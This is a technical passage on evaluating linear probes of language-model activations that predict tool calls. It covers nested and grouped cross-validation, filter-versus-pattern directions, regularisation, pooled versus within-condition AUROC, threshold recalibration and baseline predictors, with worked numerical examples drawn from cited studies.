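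Varma and Simon (2006) measured the effect in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, using simulated gene-expression data. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features, none of which differed between the classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They tuned each classifier's settings to minimise its cross-validation error. The minimum was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one type of classifier and in 38% for another. On new data, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

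Nested cross-validation removes most of this bias by making the choice of settings part of the training. With five folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside as the outer test fold.
2. Within the other four, run a complete cross-validation for every combination of layer, position and penalty, and choose the best.
3. Refit the chosen probe on all four folds.
4. Score it once on the outer test fold.
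5. Repeat with each fold as the outer test fold, and average the five scores.

Every step that learns from the data has to happen inside the loop, including calculating the means and standard deviations used for standardising. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, so the average score estimates how well the whole procedure performs. Running the selection once more on all the data then produces the probe to use. In Varma and Simon's simulations, the nested estimate came very close to the error on independent data. With plenty of prompts, a single split into training, validation and test sets serves the same purpose. Neither method helps if the same surface cues appear throughout the data.

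Esakkiraja and colleagues found their best layer with a sweep and do not describe a separate set of examples for choosing it. Choosing it on the test examples would inflate the reported AUROC, but probably only slightly. When2Call has 3,652 multiple-choice test examples, so an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.004, and taking the best of ten layers would add less than 0.01. The paper also shows layer 20 for both models on both benchmarks, which limits the gain from picking whichever layer scored best by chance in each case.

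Cheng and colleagues searched more widely, fitting a probe at every layer and each of the last 20 prompt tokens, or 720 probes for Qwen3-8B. Their TruthfulQA test set has about 245 questions, so the Matthews correlation of a probe that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of 720 such probes might reach 0.2. Choosing the best probe therefore cannot explain why the correlation exceeds 0.4 across broad ranges of layers and tokens, but it probably makes the top probe's score somewhat too high.

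### Classifier weights and the difference of means

Even with the token and layer fixed, there are two common ways to get a direction from the same labelled activations. One uses the weights of the logistic regression. The other subtracts the average activation of the no-call prompts from that of the call prompts. The two directions can differ considerably, as an example with only two coordinates shows.

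Suppose the average activation differs between call and no-call prompts by δ = (2, 0), so only the first coordinate changes with the label. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

If both classes are normally distributed with this covariance, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, and logistic regression approaches them given enough data and a weak penalty. Here

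Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] × (2, 0) ≈ (5.56, −4.44)

which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The classifier gives a large negative weight to a coordinate whose average is the same whether or not the model calls a tool.

It does so to cancel noise. The first coordinate might reflect both the disposition to call and the length of the prompt, and the second only the length. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes much of the variation due to length and leaves the gap between the classes unchanged:

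| Direction | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0), the difference of means | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Classifier weights, (1, −0.8) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

The classifier is the better detector, but its weights do not show how activations change when the model becomes more likely to call a tool. Someone who read them that way would wrongly conclude that the second coordinate affects the choice.

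Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the way the signal appears in the measurements. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the class as to the channel that has it. They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

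They also show how to turn a filter into a pattern. For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to Σ_*h* *w*, where Σ_*h* is the covariance matrix of the activations over all examples. Each entry of Σ_*h* *w* is the covariance of one activation coordinate with the probe's score. In the example above, with equally many call and no-call prompts, Σ_*h* is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which again points along the difference of means.

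Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to neural networks in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained image classifiers on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, and penalised the classifier for relying on a "background" direction. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the worst results. When they penalised the direction that best detects the background, this accuracy was only about 61 to 63%. It rose as they moved the penalised direction towards the difference of means, and levelled off around it. In their main experiments with the same frozen image model, penalising the difference of means gave more than 94%. The best detector had evidently found a coordinate that hardly varied, so the classifier could still use the background through other coordinates.

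The difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the classes. If prompts that lead to calls are also longer and more often about the weather, the direction includes length and weather. Fel and colleagues' derivation assumes that the property of interest varies independently of everything else, and they came close to this by placing the same 64 birds on both backgrounds. Gong and colleagues used similar paired prompts, though their difference of means still includes the change of verb. When2Call has no such pairs. Esakkiraja and colleagues used logistic weights to detect calls on When2Call but steered the models with a difference of means, so the probe's AUROC does not measure how well the steering direction separates the classes.

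### Why an unregularised probe can find an unused direction

Besides limiting overfitting, a stronger penalty in the fit moves a probe from filter towards pattern and makes it somewhat worse at detection. In the two-coordinate example, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights) gives weights proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + κ)), where κ is the penalty divided by the number of examples. With κ = 0 these are the classifier weights. With κ = 1 they are (1, −0.4), with an AUROC of about 0.975, and as κ grows they approach the difference of means. Logistic regression also approaches the difference of means under a very strong penalty.

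Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied what happens at the unpenalised end in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The ridge weight on each is

*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*)

where cov is the sample covariance between that component and the target, σ² is the component's variance and *n* is the number of examples. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σσ_*f*/√*n*, where σ_*f* is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about σ_*f*/(σ√*n*), which grows as the component's variance shrinks. With 8,000 examples and σ_*f* = 1, an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 10 typically gets a weight of about 0.001, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of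 about 1. A penalty puts a floor under the denominator and shrinks the second weight.

The paper tested this on Llama-2-7B, using probes that read a person's birth year from the activation at the last token of the name. It replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's activation. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade of birth should move towards the second person's. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. With the best ridge probe it fell to 7.1, and with a direction trained to make such swaps work it fell to 6.4. The ridge probe was 26 degrees from that trained direction, and the unpenalised probe was 85 degrees from it. The ridge probe gave little weight to a component with about 6,700 times the variance of its own direction, so it was not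 simply aligned with the largest variation.

Held-out data would have shown that the unpenalised Llama probe was overfitted. In a separate 80/20 split, its error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. But in the paper's other test case, a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out examples about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though moving the activations along its direction had almost no effect on the output. A good held-out score therefore doesn't show that a probe's direction affects the model's output.

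The theory covers regression on continuous targets, not logistic probes for yes-or-no labels, and the language-model results come from a single model. But the weights Σ⁻¹δ in the two-coordinate example also divide by variance, so a weakly penalised logistic probe is probably vulnerable in the same way. Standardising may make this worse, because dividing by *s_j* gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same variance as the others before the penalty applies. Emneby and colleagues centred their activations but did not rescale them. Comparing the directions of probes fitted with and without rescaling would show whether rescaling matters.

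The best penalty also depends on the probe's purpose. In both of the paper's test cases, error on the fitted data rose steadily with the penalty, while swaps or steering worked best at an intermediate value. The paper recommends choosing the penalty by how well the interventions work. For a probe that only has to predict calls, validation AUROC remains the right criterion.

These results are another reason to be cautious about the near-zero cosine between Cheng and colleagues' need and call probes. Both were fitted without an explicit penalty, so both may put much of their weight on components that hardly vary, where chance largely determines the weights. Two such probes could look unrelated even if need and calling shift the activations in similar ways. Comparing the difference-of-means directions for need and calling would avoid this problem. Fitting the call probe twice, on separate halves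 of the data, would also help. If those two directions are also nearly orthogonal, the low cosine reflects the fitting method rather than a gap between need and action.

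## Cross-validation by prompt condition, domain and dataset

Nested cross-validation stops the choice of layer from inflating a probe's score, but test prompts can still closely resemble training prompts. Many tool-use datasets combine a few system prompts, request templates and tool lists in many ways. Suppose the same 200 queries appear under four system prompts, giving 800 prompts. If we split these randomly into five folds, all four versions of a query land in the same fold less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). For about 99% of the test prompts, the probe has therefore trained on the same query under another system prompt. It has also trained on about 160 other queries under the same system prompt.

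Holding out a whole group of related prompts avoids this. Which group to hold out depends on what will be new when the probe is in use:

| Held-out group | Near-copies that random folds leave in training | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Other queries under the same instruction | The probe works under a new instruction |
| Request template | The same sentence with another city or number | It works on new wording |
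| Tool | Other requests for the same function | It works with an unfamiliar tool |
| Domain | Requests on the same subject | It works on a new subject |
| Dataset | Prompts with the same source, format and labelling method | It works on prompts that someone else collected |
| Agent run | Earlier and later steps of the same conversation | It works on new conversations |

One agent run supplies many examples, because the model decides at every step whether to call a tool. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) turns each decision into a row that contains the conversation up to that point. One of its runs, about company finances, has 16 rows, and each repeats the text of the rows before it, so all 16 belong on the same side of the split.

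Repeated attempts at one task should also stay in the same split if the probe has to work on new tasks. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs hijacked by injected instructions, divides its 12,536 runs into training, validation and test sets, but every task template occurs in all three. As the paper acknowledges, this measures how well a detector handles new runs, not new tasks. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes to predict properties of the program a coding agent is editing, such as whether it passes its tests. They ran the agent up to ten times per task and kept all runs of a task in one split. Grouping matters even more when several responses are sampled from the same prompt. Their activations at the last prompt token are identical, so a random split tests the probe on the same activations it was trained on.

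### A high score from the system prompt alone

Changing the split is only half of the solution, because the usual score can reward a probe that knows nothing about individual requests. Suppose we run 200 queries under each of four system prompts, and a "probe" gives every query the call rate of its system prompt:

| System prompt | Calls | No calls | Score for every query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 190 | 10 | 0.95 |
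| Search when unsure | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Search only if necessary | 50 | 150 | 0.25 |
| Avoid searching | 10 | 190 | 0.05 |

In total there are 370 calls and 430 non-calls, which form 370 × 430 = 159,100 pairs. To get the pooled AUROC, we count the pairs in which the call scores higher, with ties as half:

- Each call under "Always search" beats the 420 non-calls under the other prompts and ties with 10: 190 × (420 + 5) = 80,750.
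- Each call under "Search when unsure" beats 340 non-calls, ties with 80 and loses to 10: 120 × (340 + 40) = 45,600.
- Each call under "Search only if necessary" beats 190 non-calls, ties with 150 and loses to 90: 50 × (190 + 75) = 13,250.
- Each call under "Avoid searching" ties with 190 non-calls and loses to the rest: 10 × 95 = 950.

The sum is 140,550, so the pooled AUROC is 140,550/159,100 = 0.88. Within any one system prompt, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

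Only 20,900 of the pairs, or 13%, compare two queries under the same system prompt. The other 87% compare queries under different prompts, and there the score has an AUROC of 0.94:

pooled AUROC = 0.13 × 0.50 + 0.87 × 0.94 = 0.88

If the probe kept this order between system prompts and also ranked the queries perfectly within each one, its pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.95. A pooled AUROC of 0.90 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.63 within system prompts.

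Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in predictors of whether an agent's run will fail (*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*). More than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC matched runs from different combinations of task and model. They also measured AUROC using only repeated attempts at the same task by the same model. A predictor given only each combination's failure rate reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, but exactly 0.5 on this stricter comparison. Monitors that read the early part of a run, including probes on activations, mostly scored 0.50 to 0.55 on the stricter comparison.

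Pooled AUROC is sometimes the right measure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that knowing which tasks are hard helped in allocating a fixed token budget, but that stopping bad runs early helped only when the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. An operator who wants to forecast search costs across a mixture of system prompts can use a probe whose score depends only on the system prompt, but that probe would not help an operator with one system prompt predict which requests will trigger a search.

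Retraining the probe on shuffled labels, a common control, doesn't detect this problem. When Silva and colleagues ran this control, their probes' AUROC fell to 0.50, which rules out some errors in the procedure. But shuffling labels across the whole dataset also removes the link between system prompt and call rate. Shuffling labels only among queries with the same system prompt keeps that link, and a probe retrained on those labels could still reach a pooled AUROC of 0.88 in the four-prompt example.

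### Leaving out one condition at a time

Within-condition AUROC removes the credit for recognising the condition. It does not show whether the probe works in a new condition, because a probe that has seen all four system prompts may have learned a different cue for each. Leave-one-condition-out testing combines the two requirements:

1. Record each prompt's condition and the query or agent run it comes from.
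2. Set aside all prompts from one condition as the test set.
3. Remove from the training set every prompt that shares a query or run with a test prompt.
4. Choose the layer, token and penalty using only the remaining conditions, again by leaving out one at a time.
5. Standardise the activations and refit the chosen probe on all the remaining training prompts, giving calls and non-calls equal total weight.
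6. Score the test condition once. Record its numbers of calls and non-calls, its AUROC, and the shares of calls and non-calls that exceed a threshold fixed during training.
7. Repeat for every condition, and report the results for each one separately.

If all 200 queries appear under every system prompt, step 3 leaves nothing to train on, so we can also divide the queries into five groups. We then train each probe on three system prompts and four groups of queries (480 prompts) and test it on the 40 prompts that combine the held-out system prompt with the held-out queries. This takes 20 fits. To get one AUROC per system prompt, we count the winning pairs within each set of 40 and add them up across the five sets.

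The inner loop in step 4 should not use random folds, because they would favour the layer where a probe can most easily identify the system prompt. That layer may work poorly for a new system prompt.

Any correction for differences between conditions also has to be learned only from the training conditions. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) gives an example from predicting which patients respond to cancer treatment. In an early analysis, the researchers adjusted for differences between patient groups using all the data before cross-validation. Their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.995, which they recognised as leakage and discarded.

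Pooling the scores from all held-out conditions into a single AUROC can be misleading, because each condition's scores come from a different probe. Suppose the activations contain no information and, without the equal weighting in step 5, each probe predicts the call rate of its training data. When we hold out "Always search", the other three prompts have a call rate of 30%. Holding out each of the other prompts in turn gives training rates of 42%, 53% and 60%, so the prompt with the fewest calls gets the highest score. The pooled AUROC is 0.12, although the AUROC within every condition is 0.5. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* describes the same effect when researchers hold out one patient at a time. Equal weighting removes this distortion, but the scores of separately trained probes can still differ in scale.

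### Ranking and threshold

A probe can fail in a new condition in two ways that call for different repairs. It may rank the requests badly, or it may rank them well while its cut-off for predicting a call is wrong. Suppose a new system prompt adds the same vector *c* to every activation. The score becomes

*w*·(*h* + *c*) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) + *w*·*c*

If a new system prompt shifts every score by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, but the old cut-off may be useless. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 1 for calls and −1 for non-calls. The AUROC is 0.92, and a cut-off at 0 catches 84% of calls while flagging 16% of non-calls. If the new prompt adds 2 to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.92, but the same cut-off catches 99.9% of calls and flags 84% of non-calls.

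We can repair this by keeping the weights and refitting only the constant *b*. A few dozen labelled prompts from the new condition may be enough. If the AUROC within the condition is close to 0.5, no choice of cut-off helps, and we need different training data or a different direction for the probe.

A change in call rate alone also makes the probabilities wrong. If the activations for calls and for non-calls are each distributed as before, a probe calibrated on data with 50% calls will overestimate the probability of a call in a condition with 5% calls. Adding log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94, to the probe's log-odds corrects this, and lowers a predicted probability of 0.90 to 0.32.

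### Few calls and few conditions

Even when the ranking is correct, the call rate affects what the other measures mean and how precise they are. For each of the four system prompts, the table gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. It also gives the standard error of the AUROC for a probe that guesses at random, which is √((*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*)) for *m* calls and *n* non-calls, and the share of warnings that are correct if a probe catches 90% of calls and flags 10% of non-calls.

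| System prompt | Accuracy of a constant prediction | Standard error of AUROC | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 95% | 0.09 | 99% |
| Search when unsure | 60% | 0.04 | 93% |
| Search only if necessary | 75% | 0.05 | 75% |
| Avoid searching | 95% | 0.09 | 32% |

Under "Avoid searching", the probe's AUROC depends on only ten calls, and a probe that guesses at random would score above 0.65 about one time in eighteen. It is better to collect more queries for imbalanced conditions like this one than to drop them. They are often important, because an operator may care most about searches the model makes against instructions.

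Having too few conditions is a more serious limitation than having too few queries in each. Suppose a probe's within-condition AUROCs on four held-out system prompts are 0.91, 0.88, 0.62 and 0.83. Their mean is 0.81 and their standard deviation 0.13. A 95% interval for the average over similar system prompts, using the *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, runs from 0.60 to 1.02. The upper end exceeds 1, the maximum possible AUROC, because results on four conditions are weak evidence of how the probe would do on a fifth. The interval is also approximate, since the four probes share much of their training data. More queries per system prompt would make each AUROC more precise but would barely narrow the interval. A probe with no predictive power would still score above 0.5 in all four conditions one time in sixteen.

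### When the whole dataset is new

The clearest evidence that random folds can overstate a probe's performance comes from a neighbouring field, the detection of malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, some containing only attacks, some only harmless requests and some both. With five random folds, the AUROC was above 0.99 on all four models. When Fomin held out each dataset from training in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the true drop may be slightly larger.

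The official test sets for some of these datasets did not reveal the problem. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the probe had trained only on other datasets. On another, the two figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. A classifier using the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B could also identify a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. If a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, a probe that recognises the dataset can infer the label. Single-class datasets do not explain the whole drop, since Fomin found an accuracy gap of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both classes. Seven standard remedies, including removing the directions that identify datasets, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

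The held-out AUROCs are pooled over all datasets, so they have the weakness described above. Eleven of the 17 held-out datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18) have only one class, so they have no AUROC of their own and we cannot tell a poor ranking from a poor cut-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 ranged from 43% to 99.6% across datasets, and the best cut-off varied widely. The study's 95% interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, applies to new prompts from the same datasets. If we treat the datasets as the sample, the average accuracy is 81%, with an interval of roughly 72 to 89%.

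Holding out whole datasets removes the noise that comes from assigning examples to folds, but it makes differences in base rate more important. In *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of software that detects facial movements, one movement is present in 1.1% of one dataset and 64.8% of another. The paper recommends considering such differences when interpreting results across datasets.

Tatsat and Shater trained tool-use probes on decisions from Nemotron, a function-calling dataset from NVIDIA, and tested them on multi-turn BFCL conversations without retraining the probes or adjusting their cut-off. The probes read the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged over the last 32 tokens before each action. In the main version, a sparse autoencoder first expresses the activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which makes the probe easier to inspect. The labels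 are request labels, which give the correct next action according to the dataset.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Nemotron, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| BFCL, autoencoder features | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| BFCL, raw activations | 84.7% | 81.9% |

These are accuracies, and all four probes were apparently more accurate on the new dataset than on their own, one of them by less than a point. The likely reason is the base rate. On Nemotron, about half of the steps call for a tool, so a constant prediction would be right only about half the time. For BFCL, we can work out the share *t* of steps that call for a tool from the errors of the models themselves. GPT-OSS missed 10.8% of the required calls, made a call on 56.3% of the other steps, and was wrong on 16.4% of steps overall:

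0.108*t* + 0.563(1 − *t*) = 0.164

This gives *t* ≈ 0.877, and the figures for Gemma give almost the same value. Always predicting "tool" would therefore be right on about 87.7% of BFCL steps. The best probe only matches this, and the other three do worse. The probes may still rank BFCL steps well but have a poor threshold, and Tatsat and Shater conclude that thresholds need recalibration on new tools. An AUROC within BFCL could show whether the probes rank steps well, which accuracy cannot.

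### New environments, domains and prompt formats

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests its need probe on unseen environments. Each of the benchmark's three categories has five single-step environments, and the researchers trained the probe on three of the five. When tested on all five, its curves of accuracy against number of calls stayed close to those of a probe trained on every environment. But 60% of the test tasks came from environments the probe had seen. If accuracy fell by 5 points on the unseen environments and stayed the same on the others, the combined curve would drop by only 2 points. Training also included every category, so the test doesn't show whether a probe trained on arithmetic and code would work on factual questions.

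*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* also reports a stricter test, which applies the Qwen3-4B-Instruct probe, without retraining, to six question-answering datasets on which the model can search. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 on the original benchmark to between 0.67 and 0.80. Most of this drop probably occurred because the new datasets are harder for any such probe, rather than because the probe transferred poorly. Probes trained on 250 questions from each new dataset averaged 0.77, only slightly better than the transferred probe's 0.74, and on one dataset the transferred probe did better. The new datasets may be harder because they lack the benchmark's sharp contrast between trivial and impossible tasks.

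Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, report AUROCs of 0.9989 to 0.9996 at layer 18 of three Qwen2.5 models. The training and test data both include requests from all four domains (mathematics, code, search and translation). The label records whether a request needs a tool. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, never called a tool on the test requests, so its AUROC of 0.9994 can't reflect how inclined it was to call one. The researchers also created the two classes with filtering rules for each domain, which may have left easily detected differences in wording.

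To compare domains, Wang and colleagues computed a difference of means for each one. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.03, for search and translation, to 0.42, for code and translation. We can estimate what this would mean for a held-out domain. If activations vary equally in all directions within each class, and a domain's own direction has an AUROC of *A*, another direction at cosine *k* has an AUROC of

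Φ(*k* Φ⁻¹(*A*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *A* = 0.999, a cosine of 0.42 gives 0.90, a cosine of 0.17 gives 0.70, and a cosine of 0.03 gives 0.54. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these values are only a rough guide. The cosines may also be too low, because the directions come from just 320 examples across the four domains. Still, they make near-perfect results on mixed domains a weak basis for expecting the same on a fifth.

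The researchers' steering experiments suggest that the domains share more than the cosines imply. ASA adds a mixture of a domain's direction and the shared direction to the activation, or subtracts it, when a probe is confident enough. The reported rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B correspond to these numbers of calls on 96 test requests that needed a tool and 96 that did not:

| Direction added | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed |
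|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 14 |
| Shared and domain | 34 | 5 |
| Shared only | 38 | 8 |
| Domain only | 12 | 21 |
| Mismatched | 41 | 11 |

The shared direction accounted for most of the effect, and a mismatched domain direction still produced many correct calls. The mismatch mainly harmed the choice of tool, lowering the share of calls with a valid tool name from 74% to 63%. These results fit the idea that the inclination to call a tool is partly common to all domains and that the domain directions also carry information about which tool to use.

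New subjects can also be an easier test than a new prompt format. Gong and colleagues tested the direction from their paired coding prompts on web searches, database queries and e-mails, keeping the role instructions and call format the same. Adding the direction produced a call on every prompt that had not led to one, and subtracting it prevented every call. In tau²-bench conversations, which have a different format and long histories, adding it produced a call in 70.0% of cases and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers adjusted the size of the added vector for each of the three new subjects but not for tau²-bench, but success on the new subjects still did not guarantee the same success in a new format.

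*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) tests a probe for incorrect tool calls in four conditions of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers insert instructions into an agent's data. The probe did worst relative to simple measures of the model's uncertainty when the attack tried to override the system prompt. The comparison necessarily leaves out 311 records in which the model made no call. If an attack also changes how often the model calls a tool, the remaining calls may be easier or harder to judge than those in other conditions. A call probe avoids this problem because every prompt has a label.

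### Cues that every subset shares

Holding out a subset of prompts can reveal that a probe relies on a cue only if the cue's relationship with tool calling differs between subsets. Gong and colleagues' coding prompts cover Python, Java and C++ and come from four benchmarks. The verb in the prompt predicts the call in all of them, so a probe that had learned only the verb would score perfectly whichever language or benchmark we held out. Holding out verbs would be a harder test, but "build" and "add" have similar meanings, so a probe trained on one might recognise the other without tracking the model's choice.

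In multi-step data, another such cue may be whether the conversation ends with a tool's output or a new question. In Tatsat and Shater's run about company finances, the probe's probability was above 0.5 at the first step of seven of the nine requests. At every later step on the same request, it was below 0.26. The probe may have detected that no further information was needed, but it could also have detected that the conversation ended with a tool's output. That cue would transfer to any dataset in which the model usually answers once the tool has returned a result.

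Adding more datasets does not help if they were all built in the same way. Fomin notes that leaving out one dataset at a time underestimates how much performance drops in real use when the datasets share a methodology. For tool-use probes, every dataset might pair time-sensitive questions with tool calls, and requests for poems with direct answers. The test set then needs prompts that break this pattern, such as a question about today's weather that already includes the forecast, or a request for a poem about this morning's headlines. We still have to run the model on these prompts to label whether it makes a call, because it may search for the forecast anyway.

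## Simple predictors the probe has to beat

Holding out subsets can't expose a cue that every subset shares. A rival predictor that uses only that cue can show how much of the probe's score it explains. We give the rival the same prompts, labels and folds as the probe, but less information:

| Rival | What it uses | Explanation that a clear win rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt condition | Which system prompt, tool list or dataset an example comes from | The probe only recognises the condition |
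| Bag of words | How often each word occurs in the prompt | The probe only detects certain words |
| Sentence encoder | A vector for the text from a separate model | The probe only reads what the request means |
| Position | Step number, earlier calls, type of the last message | The probe only tracks how far the run has got |
| Shuffled labels | The same activations with random labels | The score comes from memorising or from an error in the procedure |
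| Output probabilities | The probabilities the model gives its next tokens | The activations add nothing to what the output layer already shows |

If a simple predictor scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the cue the predictor uses. The probe may still detect something else that predicts equally well. A useful way to measure what the activations add is to fit one classifier on the simple predictor's features and another on those features plus the activations, then calculate the increase in held-out AUROC.

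### The prompt condition

The simplest predictor assigns each prompt the call rate of its condition. In the four-prompt example it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.88, and real call rates can vary even more between conditions. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often models call a tool under several wordings of the same prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B on graph problems, one wording almost always led to a call and another almost never did (a range of 0.99 in call rate). A clause about the output format caused this difference. When every wording ended in the same sentence, the range fell to zero. A probe trained on the original wordings could score almost perfectly by detecting that clause.

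The clause also explained most of the variation for Llama-3.1-8B, whose range fell from 0.69 to 0.09 without it. Removing it had little effect on Phi-4, whose range went from 0.34 to 0.31, and raised Qwen3-8B's range from 0.10 to 0.21. Moving the tool description into the system message changed each model's highest call rate by 0.24 to 0.51. The condition should therefore include everything the experimenter varied, even details that seem to be only formatting.

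This predictor has no information about conditions held out of its training data. For those conditions, we can give it measurable features instead, such as the prompt's length, the number of tools and whether a formatting clause is present.

### The words in the prompt

A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and fits a logistic regression to word counts. The usual version, TF-IDF, multiplies each count by log(*N*/*N_w*), where *N* is the number of prompts and *N_w* is the number that contain the word. In a set of 1,000 prompts, this factor is 2.3 for a word that occurs in 100 prompts and 0.01 for one that occurs in 990. The classifier's input should be the whole prompt, including the system instruction and the tool list, because the probe's activations reflect all of it.

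*Why2Speak* (2026) compared activation probes with a TF-IDF text classifier for models that decide whether to act or abstain. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did only modestly better than the classifier. After the reasoning, they did much better, and the paper concludes that information about the decision builds up as the model reasons. But the later probes had access to the reasoning, while the classifier still had only the input. A fairer baseline would include the reasoning text too, since a model often states its plan there.

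A large margin over word counts can also be misleading. When Gong and colleagues crossed two request verbs with two tools, Qwen3-8B always opened a call if the verb suited the tool, and did so much less often if it did not. A bag-of-words classifier adds a weight for the verb to a weight for the tool. Its AUROC on these 400 requests can't exceed 0.62 with any choice of weights, because the call depends on whether the verb and tool fit together. A predictor that looks up the call rate of each combination reaches 0.96. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would therefore beat the word counts easily, but could still detect nothing beyond the pairing of verb and tool. For a fair comparison, the bag-of-words classifier should also include products of features, such as "verb is *review* and tool is *submit review*".

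### The meaning of the request

"Will it rain tomorrow?" and "What's the forecast?" share no words, so a bag-of-words representation treats them as unrelated. A sentence encoder gives them similar vectors, which makes it a stronger baseline. Wu and colleagues used a sentence encoder to test their own method, which deals with which tool the model chooses once it is going to call one.

The method needs no training. It averages the activations from a few example requests for each tool into one vector, then predicts the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to a new request's activation. The encoder used for comparison, BGE-small, applied the same rule to the request alone, without a tool list. In one comparison on BFCL, the encoder's predictions were correct for 87% of requests, against 58 to 76% for predictions from the activations of three instruction-tuned models. On MetaTool,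 whose lists contain similar tools, the encoder's accuracy was 75% on 995 requests. Accuracy from the activations was 72% for Gemma 3 4B, 43% for Qwen 3 4B and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B.

MetaTool's correct tool is a request label, so a good reader of requests should find it whether or not the model's activations hold a decision. To see whether the activations hold anything specific to the model, we need cases where the model departs from the label. Wu and colleagues took each model's wrong calls and counted how many of the wrong tools each predictor named:

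| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 274 | 227 | 282 |
| Named by the model's own activations | 156 | 104 | 62 |
| Named by the sentence encoder | 73 | 67 | 67 |
| Named by the closest tool description | 106 | 97 | 104 |
| Named by another model's activations | 94 | 94 | 125 or 97 |

The last row is a valuable control that few probe studies include. Another language model given the same request and tool list may favour the same wrong tool. If its activations predict the first model's errors just as well, the probe may be detecting an interpretation that any competent model would form. Only Gemma's own activations clearly beat every rival. Llama's had a small lead. Gemma's and Llama's activations, which gave the two numbers shown for Qwen, both predicted Qwen's errors better than its own did. These counts are exploratory because the researchers added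 the comparisons with tool descriptions and other models, and the whole Qwen column, after seeing their first results.

### Keeping the request and changing the answer

Language models sometimes choose a different tool when the same tools appear in a different order. Wu and colleagues used this to separate the model's choice from the meaning of the request. They ran each MetaTool request under two orders of its ten tools and kept the requests where the model's choice changed. Each kept request gives two trials, one per order.

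A predictor that reads only the request and the set of tools must make the same guess in both trials. If it names the answer from the first order, it is right in the first trial and wrong in the second. Over all the trials, it therefore names the answer from the same order exactly as often as the answer from the other order. A readout that follows the model's choice should favour the same order:

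| | Trials | Names the answer from the same order | Names the answer from the other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 328 | 172 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 326 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 252 | 92 | 80 |

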